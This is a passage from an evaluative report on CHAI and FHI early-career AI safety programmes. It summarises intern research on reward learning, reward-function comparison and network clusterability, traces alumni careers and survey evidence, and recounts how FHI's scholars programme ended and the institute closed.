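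The robot can turn this into an inference about her reward function:

1. It starts with a guess at the weights θ that Alice puts on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. It works out how a person with those weights would behave, assuming that she usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of events that would have left the room as it is now.
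4. It adjusts the weights to make this total as large as possible.

The total is the likelihood of the room given the weights:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋ₜ, a₋ₜ, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀, a₀ | θ)

The state s₀ is the room as the robot finds it. The sum covers every combination of states and actions over the previous t steps, because the robot saw none of them.

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room if she were indifferent to it, and on 5% of them if she were careful. After one trip, the probability that the vase is intact is 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.95 if she is careful, so an intact vase is weak evidence that she cares. After five trips, the probabilities are about 0.03 and 0.77, so an intact vase is about 25 times as likely if she is careful.

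The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified and acts on the sum. Shah and colleagues tested this in five small simulated environments, one of which had an easy and a hard version. Their method succeeded in five of the six cases, while a robot that followed only the specified reward succeeded in one. In one case the robot saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and went on picking them without any instruction. Two other methods that penalise changes to the environment could not do this, because picking an apple is a change.

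In the failure case, the robot broke a vase that was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would almost certainly have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

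The robot needed a complete model of how its environment worked, and the researchers chose the features by hand. It also had to assume how long Alice had been acting. If it assumed she had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it inferred she could not have wanted apples very much.

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, the master's student from Amsterdam, shared first authorship with Rohin Shah, a PhD student at CHAI. Jordan Alexander, an intern from Stanford, was the third author. According to a footnote, both interns did the work at Berkeley.

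*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to more complex simulated robots by training a network to work backwards from the observed state. The robots performed fairly well on their tasks after seeing only a few states, but the method could not fully replace other information about the reward. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) used the likelihood from the vase paper as one of several sources of evidence. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried the idea in a real home.

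### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Any method of reward learning raises the question of whether the learned reward function is right. Researchers usually tested this by training an agent on it. If the agent failed, they could not tell whether the reward function or the training was at fault. The agent could also succeed even though the reward function was wrong. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, it will still correctly choose A, and the mistake will appear only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C.

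During his first internship at DeepMind, Adam Gleave developed a way to compare two reward functions without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues called it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has two steps:

1. Remove differences that cannot change the best behaviour. A programmer might, for instance, give an agent points for reaching a promising place and take them away again when it leaves. This is called potential shaping, and it never changes which behaviour is best.
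2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions from one state to another. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward makes no difference.

For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward in step 1 is:

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

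The discount factor γ determines how much less the agent values a reward that comes one step later. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward available from the state where the move ends and subtracts the average reward available from the state where it starts. The last term removes any constant.

A toy example has two places, home and goal, and a discount factor of 0.5. Reward A gives one point for every step that ends at the goal. Reward B gives two points for arriving at the goal and subtracts two for leaving. Under both, the best plan is to go to the goal and stay there. Reward C gives one point for every move between the two places, so the best plan is to keep moving.

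| Transition | A | B | C | A adjusted | B adjusted | C adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Home to goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal to home | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay at goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Under B, the average reward is 1 for a step from home, −1 for a step from the goal, and 0 overall. The adjusted reward for going from home to goal is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. After the adjustment, A and B are identical, so the distance between them is 0; without the adjustment, it would have been 0.38. A and C have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71.

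The main experiment used a maze in which the agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained agents on each. They also tested the reward functions in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better. The two distance columns use different samples of transitions, one from an agent moving at random and the other from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

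| Reward function | Distance, random sample | Distance, mixed sample | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
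| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned reward functions with small EPIC distances produced nearly expert agents in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced poor ones. The researchers designed another reward function, "Mirage", to get a misleadingly small distance. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so the random sample missed the problem. EPIC's reliability therefore depends on the sample of transitions.

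ICLR accepted the paper for its 2021 conference and, according to Gleave, placed it among the top 20% of accepted papers. He was first author, but he was near the end of the second year of his PhD when the internship began, so an undergraduate at CHAI could not reasonably expect the same result from three months' work.

Other researchers soon used EPIC and found weaknesses in it. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) used it to train agents as well as to evaluate reward functions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objected that step 1 evaluates the learned reward function on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its outputs may be badly wrong.

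*STARC* (2023) makes a more fundamental criticism of EPIC. Gleave and colleagues had proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by following the wrong reward function, but their limit depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even when the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour is small. *STARC* proves that no measure of EPIC's type can guarantee a small loss relative to that gap, and it proposes a family of measures that can. Its authors include Gleave and Erik Jenner, a CHAI intern in 2021. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC, so this line of work was still active about six years after the internship.

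### Looking inside a learned reward function

EPIC is most useful when researchers know the true reward function, as they do in a benchmark. In most practical uses of reward learning, nobody can write down the true reward function, so researchers can't compare the learned one with it. Eric Michaud, a Berkeley undergraduate whom Gleave mentored at CHAI in the summer of 2020, worked on this problem. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) investigates what a learned reward function responds to.

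The researchers trained the reward functions directly on correct reward values, which should have been easier than learning from inconsistent human judgements. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. When a map suggested that the network relied on a particular object, they edited the image to test this.

In one small environment, the agent earned a point for standing on a goal block in one of two corners. The learned reward function gave the right values in training, but the saliency maps suggested that it did so only by outputting 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. This worked because the agent hid the goal when it stood on it. When the researchers removed the goal from the picture, the function output nearly 1, as if the agent had succeeded. When they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, it output nearly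 0.

An agent trained on this faulty reward with two goals still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because the faulty reward was slightly higher for covering a goal than for covering none. If the environment had contained an object that destroyed all the goals, the agent would have gone straight to it and failed badly.

The researchers found a similar problem in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network focused mostly on the score display. The displayed score changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the network could predict rewards without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network focused on the ball.

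In Seaquest, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712 with the score display visible and 540 with it hidden. An agent trained on the true reward scored 1,746 and 934. The learned reward became much noisier when the display was hidden, but the agent still learned something from it. Michaud and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can show what a reward function depends on but do not reliably predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

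Michaud was the first author of the paper, which appeared at a workshop. The following year, Jenner and Gleave published a related workshop paper on preprocessing reward functions to make them easier to interpret. Progress on the underlying tools has been slow. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most researchers who apply saliency maps to reinforcement learning agents still make a few for a single agent and judge them by eye. It found only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically.

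### Clusters in neural networks

Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, interned at CHAI in the summer of 2020 with Daniel Filan as his mentor. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether a trained network divides into groups of neurons, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. If it did, researchers might be able to study one group at a time.

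They used an existing algorithm to divide each network into 12 groups and calculated the "normalised cut":

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

For each group Xᵢ, W is the total strength of the group's connections to neurons outside it, and vol is the total strength of all its neurons' connections. A lower n-cut means the network divides more cleanly. Before training, small networks with fully connected layers had an n-cut of 10.2 to 10.4, so on average about 86% of each group's connection strength led outside the group.

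Training makes some connections much stronger than others, and this alone can lower the n-cut. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths within each layer and compared the real network with the shuffled versions. Large image-recognition networks trained by other teams were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on how the researchers had trained them.

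To test a possible cause of clustering, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. Networks trained to give the last digit of the sum of two unrelated digits were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on pictures where both halves showed the same digit. This fits the idea that clusters form when separate parts of a network handle separate problems. However, the researchers defined the groups only by their connections, so a low n-cut does not show that any group has a function a person could name. It is unclear how much researchers have used the measure since.

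Two of the paper's three primary authors, Casper and Shlomi Hod, had been CHAI interns. The project began before Casper's internship. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* had already presented the shuffling test in March 2020, and reported that five of ten networks trained on a set of small colour photographs were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions. Casper therefore joined a project that already had a method and puzzling results to explain, which is probably one reason he could contribute so much as an undergraduate.

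### How many interns published

Most CHAI projects lead to first-author workshop papers, according to Effective Altruism's summary of the 2026 call. Workshops at machine learning conferences publish early or smaller work and are usually easier to get into than the main conferences.

The summer 2020 cohort is the easiest to check because CHAI published a mentor and topic for each of its eight interns. Michaud's paper matches his topic and fits the summary's description. Casper's also matches his topic, but he shared first authorship and it may not have been a workshop paper. Gleave's CV lists no paper with his other intern that summer, Sergei Volodin, who worked on defending agents against opponents trained to exploit them. The other five interns had different mentors and may well have published with them.

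The confirmed count is therefore two of eight, and the true figure is probably much higher. The corresponding counts are at least three of the nine interns named in CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) and at least five of the thirteen whom CHAI welcomed in 2021. None of these figures can confirm or refute a claim about most projects.

Following one mentor whose publications are all listed in one place is a better test. Gleave lists his papers and the students he has advised, and CHAI has named eight of those students as interns.

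| Intern | Cohort | Paper with Gleave | Intern's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Tucker | 2017 or 2018 | *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, 2018 | First |
| Eric Michaud | 2020 | *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020 | First |
| Sergei Volodin | 2020 | None listed | None |
| Erik Jenner | 2021 | *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, 2021 | First |
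| Pavel Czempin | 2021 | *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, 2022 | First |
| Lauro Langosco | 2021 | *Training Equilibria in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022 | First |
| Yawen Duan | 2021 | *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022 | Second |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | 2021 | *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2023 | Second |

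Five of the eight interns were first author on a workshop paper with their mentor, and seven published something with him. This supports the claim, but only for one unusually productive mentor. The count of five also depends on a few doubtful cases. Langosco went on to a PhD at Cambridge, where Krueger, a co-author of his 2022 paper, also worked, so the paper may have come from the PhD. Without that paper, the count would be four of eight, which isn't a majority.

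### Why papers are an incomplete measure

A count of papers misses nearly all failed projects. An intern who spends three months on an idea that does not work, or who leaves early for a job, usually has nothing to publish. Someone searching for papers by Volodin and Gleave cannot tell whether the project failed, ran out of time or led to a paper with other people. A count can also miss papers that appear late. Farrugia-Roberts's paper came out two years after CHAI welcomed him, so a count made in 2022 would have recorded him as unpublished.

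Searching by name can also turn up papers that didn't come from an internship. Johannes Treutlein worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning as a CHAI intern in 2020, and four years later he wrote a paper about language models with Evans. That paper is very unlikely to have come from his internship. A fair count has to match papers by topic and date as well as by name.

Some internships were useful without producing a good paper. Neel Nanda's, for example, helped persuade him to work on AI safety, although he did not much enjoy the research. An intern who discovered that research did not suit them would also count as a failure if judged only by publications.

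It is even harder to tell from papers who contributed what. CHAI's mentors usually supplied the project, helped choose the methods and could rewrite the text, so an intern's first-author paper may owe a great deal to the mentor. A paper credited to a mentor can also owe a great deal to an intern. In February 2019, the month the vase paper came out, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) called it "his recent paper" and credited him with two blog posts about it. Krasheninnikov had shared first authorship of the paper and co-wrote one of the posts, which Robohub republished as *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019).

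Even a full account of who did what would not show how much difference the intern made. Without an intern, Shah might have written the vase paper alone a few months later, found another collaborator, or dropped the idea. The clustering project does have an earlier version to compare with, which shows that Filan already had the central idea and the test before Casper arrived.

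## Where interns and scholars went next

A placement can also succeed by starting a career, whether or not it leads to a paper. It is fairer to judge this by people whom a host named before anyone knew how their careers would turn out than by the best-known alumni, whom programmes tend to cite and who are bound to look impressive. Two groups named this early are the nine CHAI interns listed for 2017 and 2018 and the ten scholars who left FHI's Research Scholars Programme in autumn 2020.

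### The nine CHAI interns

In January 2019 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) listed new positions for only two of the nine, Beth Barnes and Chris Cundy. CHAI's staff page has biographies of these two and four others. Barnes's biography makes it fairly clear that her "position" at DeepMind was a job as research assistant to the chief scientist, not another internship.

| Intern | First known step afterwards | Latest known position | Still current in 2025 or 2026? |
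|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | DeepMind, research assistant | Head of METR | Yes, in 2025 |
| Chris Cundy | PhD at Stanford | PhD at Stanford | Unknown |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Another stay at CHAI | Master's student in Amsterdam | No, dates from about 2019 |
| Alex Turner | Continued his PhD in Oregon | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Probably |
| Matthew Rahtz | DeepMind, research engineer | DeepMind, research engineer | Unknown |
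| Steven Wang | CHAI, research engineer, 2018–2021 | Finished a master's at ETH Zurich in 2023 | No |
| Aaron Tucker | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| James Drain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jordan Alexander | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

At least five of the nine (Barnes, Cundy, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Wang) did more work on AI safety after an internship. Krasheninnikov counts only because of a later stay at CHAI. Rahtz went to an AI company, but his biography does not describe his work there. What the other three did next is unknown, and nobody is known to have moved into policy, biosecurity or a job outside AI. The share who continued in AI safety is between 56% and 100%. The range for the share working in AI safety in 2025 or 2026 is much wider, because only Barnes and Turner have positions that are probably recent.

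CHAI's page is out of date. In September 2026 it still described Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI, although she had left and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It listed Krasheninnikov as a second-year master's student and described a psychology professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Turner appeared twice, once as a fourth-year PhD student and once as a scientist at Google DeepMind.

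Turner has a second entry because he returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022. Wang's biography runs to 2023, probably because he too had been on the staff. CHAI has kept better track of the interns who came back, who are also the most likely to have stayed in AI safety. An intern who became a schoolteacher would still have an old student biography or none at all. Five of the six interns with a biography continued in AI safety, but 83% is probably too high for the whole group.

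The page lists some interns' next steps as plans. Rafael Albert, an intern in 2021, planned to be a trading intern at Jane Street and then begin graduate study in machine learning. The page does not record whether he returned to AI safety.

### The ten scholars who left FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published the next steps of eight departing scholars in 2020. Two others did not want their plans made public. FHI does not seem to have published a later follow-up, so the positions of all ten in 2025 or 2026 are marked as unknown.

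| Scholar | First step after the programme | Area | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher on FHI's AI safety team | AI safety | Unknown |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of an Oxford DPhil in autonomous machines | Other AI work | Unknown |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoc at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | Other AI work | Unknown |
| Ashwin Acharya | Analyst at a Georgetown technology policy centre | Policy | Unknown |
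| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team | Biosecurity | Unknown |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme | Elsewhere | Unknown |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | Elsewhere | Unknown |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | Elsewhere | Unknown |
| Two scholars | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

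Only one of the ten clearly went into AI safety research. Bajgar's doctorate may have been on the subject, and the two who kept their plans private may also have worked on it, so the number could be as high as four. Even four in ten is a smaller share than the lowest estimate for CHAI's interns. But FHI wanted people with broad interests, and only about a quarter of the research it publicised from the Research Scholars Programme was on technical AI safety, so the smaller share does not make the programme less successful.

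Five of the eight stayed at the University of Oxford, three of them in jobs at FHI. Acharya and Tierney were starting or finishing a master's, and Nelson and Bajgar a DPhil. For these four, the programme did not replace a conventional qualification. Ben West had worried that it would for life scientists who joined. Gooen received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for his institute, almost as much as the $218,000 the fund recommended for the whole Research Scholars Programme in a 2020 round.

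David Manheim predicted in August 2020 that the scholars would see the main benefits five years later, especially in policy and academic jobs outside the effective altruism movement. Acharya's move into policy and Prunkl's into an academic post are some evidence for this, though both came within months, sooner than he expected. The notice does not give the employers' reasons for hiring them, and either might have got the job without two years at FHI.

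Having a prestigious programme on their CVs made little difference at first to the three who stayed at FHI, because their employer already knew them. They would have needed it when the institute closed in April 2024, if not before. Nobody seems to have asked the scholars in 2025 what the programme had done for them, so Manheim's prediction remains largely untested.

Five years may also be too soon to judge the programme. In Cotton-Barratt's 2020 question-and-answer session, a reader asked which of the four time horizons from his talk on AI he had in mind for it. He chose mainly the "next-generation" horizon of about 40 years, with one of about 15 years as an important secondary target. On the shorter horizon, the programme would be judged around 2035.

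### People who held several placements

Some people appear in the records of two or three hosts. According to CHAI, Neel Nanda spent a year on placements under Michael Cohen at FHI, Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind and Daniel Filan at CHAI. Each host could fairly list him as a former intern who became a leading researcher, so adding up the three lists would count him three times.

Cundy, one of the nine CHAI interns, also worked at FHI, where he and Owain Evans studied how people could supervise AI systems on complex tasks. He had studied physics at Cambridge and then switched to a master's in computer science. Sören Mindermann worked at FHI, at CHAI and at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, before starting a DPhil in computer science at Oxford. By then he had degrees in machine learning, mathematics and Future Planet Studies.

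FHI was funding Joar Skalse's doctorate at Oxford when CHAI took him on as a remote collaborator in 2021 to work with Adam Gleave on the theory of reward learning. He had come top of his year in computer science and philosophy at Oxford before either centre supported him.

The supervisors moved among the same group of centres. Cohen later became a postdoc at CHAI, and Evans is one of its affiliates. David Krueger, the DeepMind intern who had probably been at FHI before that, is also a CHAI affiliate and is now an assistant professor in Montreal. Someone might get a second placement because of skills learned in the first or a recommendation from its supervisor. The two hosts might also have been looking for the same qualities, in which case the first placement need not have helped.

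The early company interns whose careers are on record also stayed in AI research, though not always in AI safety. Gleave founded FAR AI. Smitha Milli, who was at OpenAI in 2017, finished a Berkeley PhD in 2022 and went to Meta, where she studies systems that interact with people in feedback loops, such as Twitter's ranking algorithm.

### From intern to CHAI doctoral student

At least four interns returned to CHAI for a PhD, after gaps of between one and three years.

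| Former intern | Internship | In between | Start of PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Jenner | 2021 | Master's in AI at Amsterdam | Autumn 2022 |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2020 | Master's in computer science at Toronto | Autumn 2022 |
| Michelle Li | 2021 | Degree at MIT, then two years at Waymo | Autumn 2024 |
| Julian Yocum | Probably 2023 | Master's at MIT | Autumn 2024 |

CHAI lists 20 current PhD students, and at least four of them, a fifth, are former interns. Those four are only about 5% of the 77 or more people known to have been interns. The internship has been a useful source of students for CHAI, but it is unlikely to lead a new intern to a place there.

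An internship might help with admission because a professor choosing among hundreds of strong applicants can ask a current student what it was like to work with one of them for three months. The intern also learns whether the group is a good place to spend five years. Jenner, for example, worked with Gleave on interpreting reward functions, then returned as a student of Stuart Russell, CHAI's director. He has since helped supervise an intern.

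Yocum's case is less clear, because his adviser at MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, could have recommended him to Russell whether or not Yocum had ever been an intern. Hadfield-Menell had been one of CHAI's three advisers for the 2017 internship and had since become a professor. Li's two years at Waymo, the self-driving car company, included work on reward learning and would have strengthened anyone's application.

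### Would they have got there anyway?

The evidence that the programmes caused these careers is strongest where a career changed direction at a known moment. Turner found a new PhD adviser because he wanted to do the 2018 internship, and Nanda became convinced during his year of placements that he could do useful work on AI safety. Wang went directly from an internship to a job at CHAI, which had seen his work, and three people at FHI moved into other posts there in the same way. Because the field had so few employers, a few months at one of them could plausibly matter more than in other fields.

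Former interns can also bring in people whom a list of alumni would leave out. Stephen Casper, who worked on clusters in neural networks at CHAI in 2020, later taught practical machine learning to a student named Max. Max then interned at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and later received a job offer from someone he met there. Asya includes his story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* as one of several she collected from people whose work she rated highly.

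The hosts may have admitted people who were already likely to succeed. Before her internship, Barnes had co-founded a Cambridge student society on improving the long-run future, which had set up a group in the UK Parliament to represent future generations. Wang became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours' career guide. One FHI scholar told rosehadshar that they had already led the research wing of another organisation. All three had shown unusual motivation or ability before they joined the programmes.

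This selection effect can make a programme look very effective even if it changes nobody's career. Suppose 250 people apply for ten places, and 30 of them will end up working in AI safety whether or not they are admitted. The selectors are good at recognising these 30 and fill seven of the ten places with them. Later, 70% of those admitted work in the field, compared with 23 of the 240 people rejected, or about 10%.

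Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected would remove much of this difference, because selectors can barely tell the two groups apart. FHI's organisers privately made a similar comparison, using people who had nearly joined. Neither CHAI nor FHI seems to have published a follow-up of rejected applicants.

Ryan Kidd applied unsuccessfully to FHI while he was moving from physics into AI safety, though Asya does not say for which post. He then joined the MATS pilot and sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

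Kidd's case shows that a rejection from FHI did not have to end a career in AI safety. But he is traceable only because he succeeded, and he had somewhere else to go. Someone CHAI rejected in 2017 had far fewer alternatives, so the rejection could have done more harm. The early programmes may therefore have made more difference to each person than similar programmes do now, even if they chose people the same way.

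### What researchers said had influenced them

Surveys of people already in the field partly answer the objection, because respondents report what brought them there. Open Philanthropy ran the most detailed one between September and November 2020. It had up to 217 respondents, most of them involved or interested in work for the long-term future, which included AI safety among other subjects.

Respondents first wrote down anything since age 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Each then chose the four most important factors, such as a book, a parent or a conversation. Later they rated 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups from a list. An organisation gained 10 points for helping "a lot", 3 for helping and 1 for helping slightly, and lost the same numbers of points for harm.

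FHI did well on both kinds of question. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents (under 8%) named it among their four factors, but it still ranked fifth before Open Philanthropy weighted the answers. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose put FHI in the group of influences that scored well on every measure, along with 80,000 Hours and university effective altruism groups. CHAI is not in that group or the one below it.

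FHI's score in the survey is better evidence of the institute's influence than of its programmes' influence. Respondents could have named FHI because they worked there, attended a talk or knew someone on the staff. Rose thought most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, and the first research scholars arrived only in October 2018. The score therefore has little to do with the Research Scholars Programme, though it may partly reflect the earlier internships.

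The answers also depended on how the questions were asked. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% included an organisation, written work or discussion group among their own four factors, but named one they had left out as a top influence when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy suspected that some people had instead answered the easier question of whether they liked an organisation. OpenAI's high score came partly from its own employees, whose answers Open Philanthropy had given extra weight. FHI's staff could have raised its score in the same way.

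The choice of respondents is a more serious problem. Open Philanthropy invited people whom it or its advisers already considered promising, and it expected to have missed many others, some because the advisers did not know them. Rose described the results as mainly data about success stories. Open Philanthropy would almost certainly not have invited a scholar who disliked FHI and left for an unrelated career, or a rejected applicant who gave up.

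The respondents' education supports the selection objection. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. All the AI safety researchers interviewed for Nonlinear, an organisation that supports work in the field, had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most had done research as undergraduates. People with this background had many routes into research besides an internship.

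A second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents and again asked for four influences without giving a list. Asya, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published part of the results.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

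CHAI does not appear in the published table, where the smallest entry has five mentions. More people named Nick Bostrom's writing than named FHI, the institute he founded. Asya's team funds many of the programmes near the top of the table, and she wrote the article to persuade people to take up this kind of work. She had less reason to favour FHI, though, because it had already closed.

FHI's 3% looks small partly because its programmes were small. If all 19 scholars from the first two cohorts had answered the survey and named FHI, they would have made up less than 6% of respondents. University groups reach far more people, so they can be named more often even if they do much less for each member. To compare the two fairly, the survey would have needed to report how many respondents had taken part in each programme and what share of them named it.

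A more useful follow-up comes from another programme, BlueDot Impact's online course. *2022 AI alignment course impact* traced the people who were offered places, using their websites, professional profiles and a survey in January 2024. Of 342 people, 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were doing so about full-time two years later. BlueDot did not credit the whole increase of 105 to the course.

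BlueDot Impact checked the original application forms of the 105 new entrants. Of these, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to start. The organisers credited the course with speeding them up, a smaller benefit than bringing people into the field. The other 20, about one in five, had expressed no interest in such a career, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

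BlueDot Impact was judging its own course and had no comparison group of rejected applicants, so even one in five could be too high. CHAI's share could be lower, since people who apply for an AI safety internship usually want to work on AI safety already, or higher, since three months with a mentor should change more careers than a part-time course. If CHAI has kept its applicants' cover letters, it could divide both its former interns and the applicants it rejected in the same way.

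## How FHI's scholars programme ended and the institute closed

FHI's Research Scholars Programme had stopped admitting people by 2021, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The obstacle was a hiring and fundraising freeze imposed by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, rather than a lack of money.

### From the last call to the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed its last call for scholars, which offered about eight places from spring 2021, in September 2020. FHI's closing statement dated the freeze to 2020 without giving a month, while the journalist Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, put it in late 2020. A late date fits the call better than an earlier one, since FHI is unlikely to have advertised about eight salaried posts in the summer if it could not fill them. The freeze seems to have begun while FHI was choosing its scholars or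 soon afterwards, before any of them could start.

It is unclear whether any of the eight ever started. Ough wrote that the freeze meant no new research scholars, but also that it was occasionally eased through negotiation. At least one researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 seems to have had an offer since late 2020, so a few people chosen before the freeze may have been able to join. The second intake, of ten people, is the last that certainly began.

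FHI did not announce that the programme had ended. In a later notice, it told readers to expect applications to open in 2021, but said the timing was more uncertain than in previous years, partly because of the pandemic. It did not mention the freeze. The same page lists scholars' work from 2021, so FHI was still editing it that year and presumably still hoped to recruit. There seems to have been no later call for applications. According to Sandberg, FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, which may be why the notice stayed online.

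If all eight scholars started in spring 2021, their two-year contracts would have ended in spring 2023, a year before the institute closed. If none did, the last scholars probably left in 2021 or 2022, when the second intake's contracts ended. Either way, the programme was over, or nearly over, when the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.

| Date | Event | Source |
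|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Last call for research scholars closes | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising | Ough |
| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves the university | Sandberg |
| August 2021 | Cotton-Barratt, director of the scholars programme, resigns | Ough |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration, leaves; staff numbers are back to their 2017 level | Ough |
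| January to August 2023 | The university suspends and investigates Nick Bostrom | Ough |
| Late 2023 | Faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | Future of Humanity Institute |

Some staff learned of the closure by accident. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, was at his desk in March 2024 when a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. Oxford's online repository lists Sandberg's final report as received on 12 April, and the report gives 16 April as the day of closure, so staff evidently knew the date in advance.

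### How a freeze stops a programme that has money

FHI's scholars were university employees. Before one could start work, several things had to happen, and FHI controlled very few of them:

1. A donor agrees to pay for the post.
2. The university accepts the grant, and the money reaches FHI's account within the faculty.
3. FHI gets permission to recruit, and an appointment panel chooses someone.
4. The university issues a contract and, for many foreign scholars, supports a visa application.

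The fundraising freeze kept FHI from raising new money, and the hiring freeze kept it from offering contracts with the money it already had, so a willing donor could not solve either problem.

The process was slow even before the freeze. FHI's administrators once counted the emails they had to read and write to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The total was 308, which they jokingly made a unit of work called "the Oxford". Ough describes a more serious case from the first wave of COVID-19, when Jan Kulveit wanted to extend a forecasting project he led at FHI to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the money was for outside software engineers, so the extension did not happen.

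Donors kept offering money during the freeze. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for FHI's early-career programmes. The money was to go through the University of Oxford, according to Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants. It is unknown whether FHI could spend any of it on scholars. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $400,000 for administration and operations. This grant went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

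Paying through a charity avoided the fundraising freeze but could not provide an Oxford employment contract. Donors could have supported the same eight people as independent researchers. The eight would then have had a salary and perhaps a desk nearby, but not the university post that several scholars had valued or the visa that came with it.

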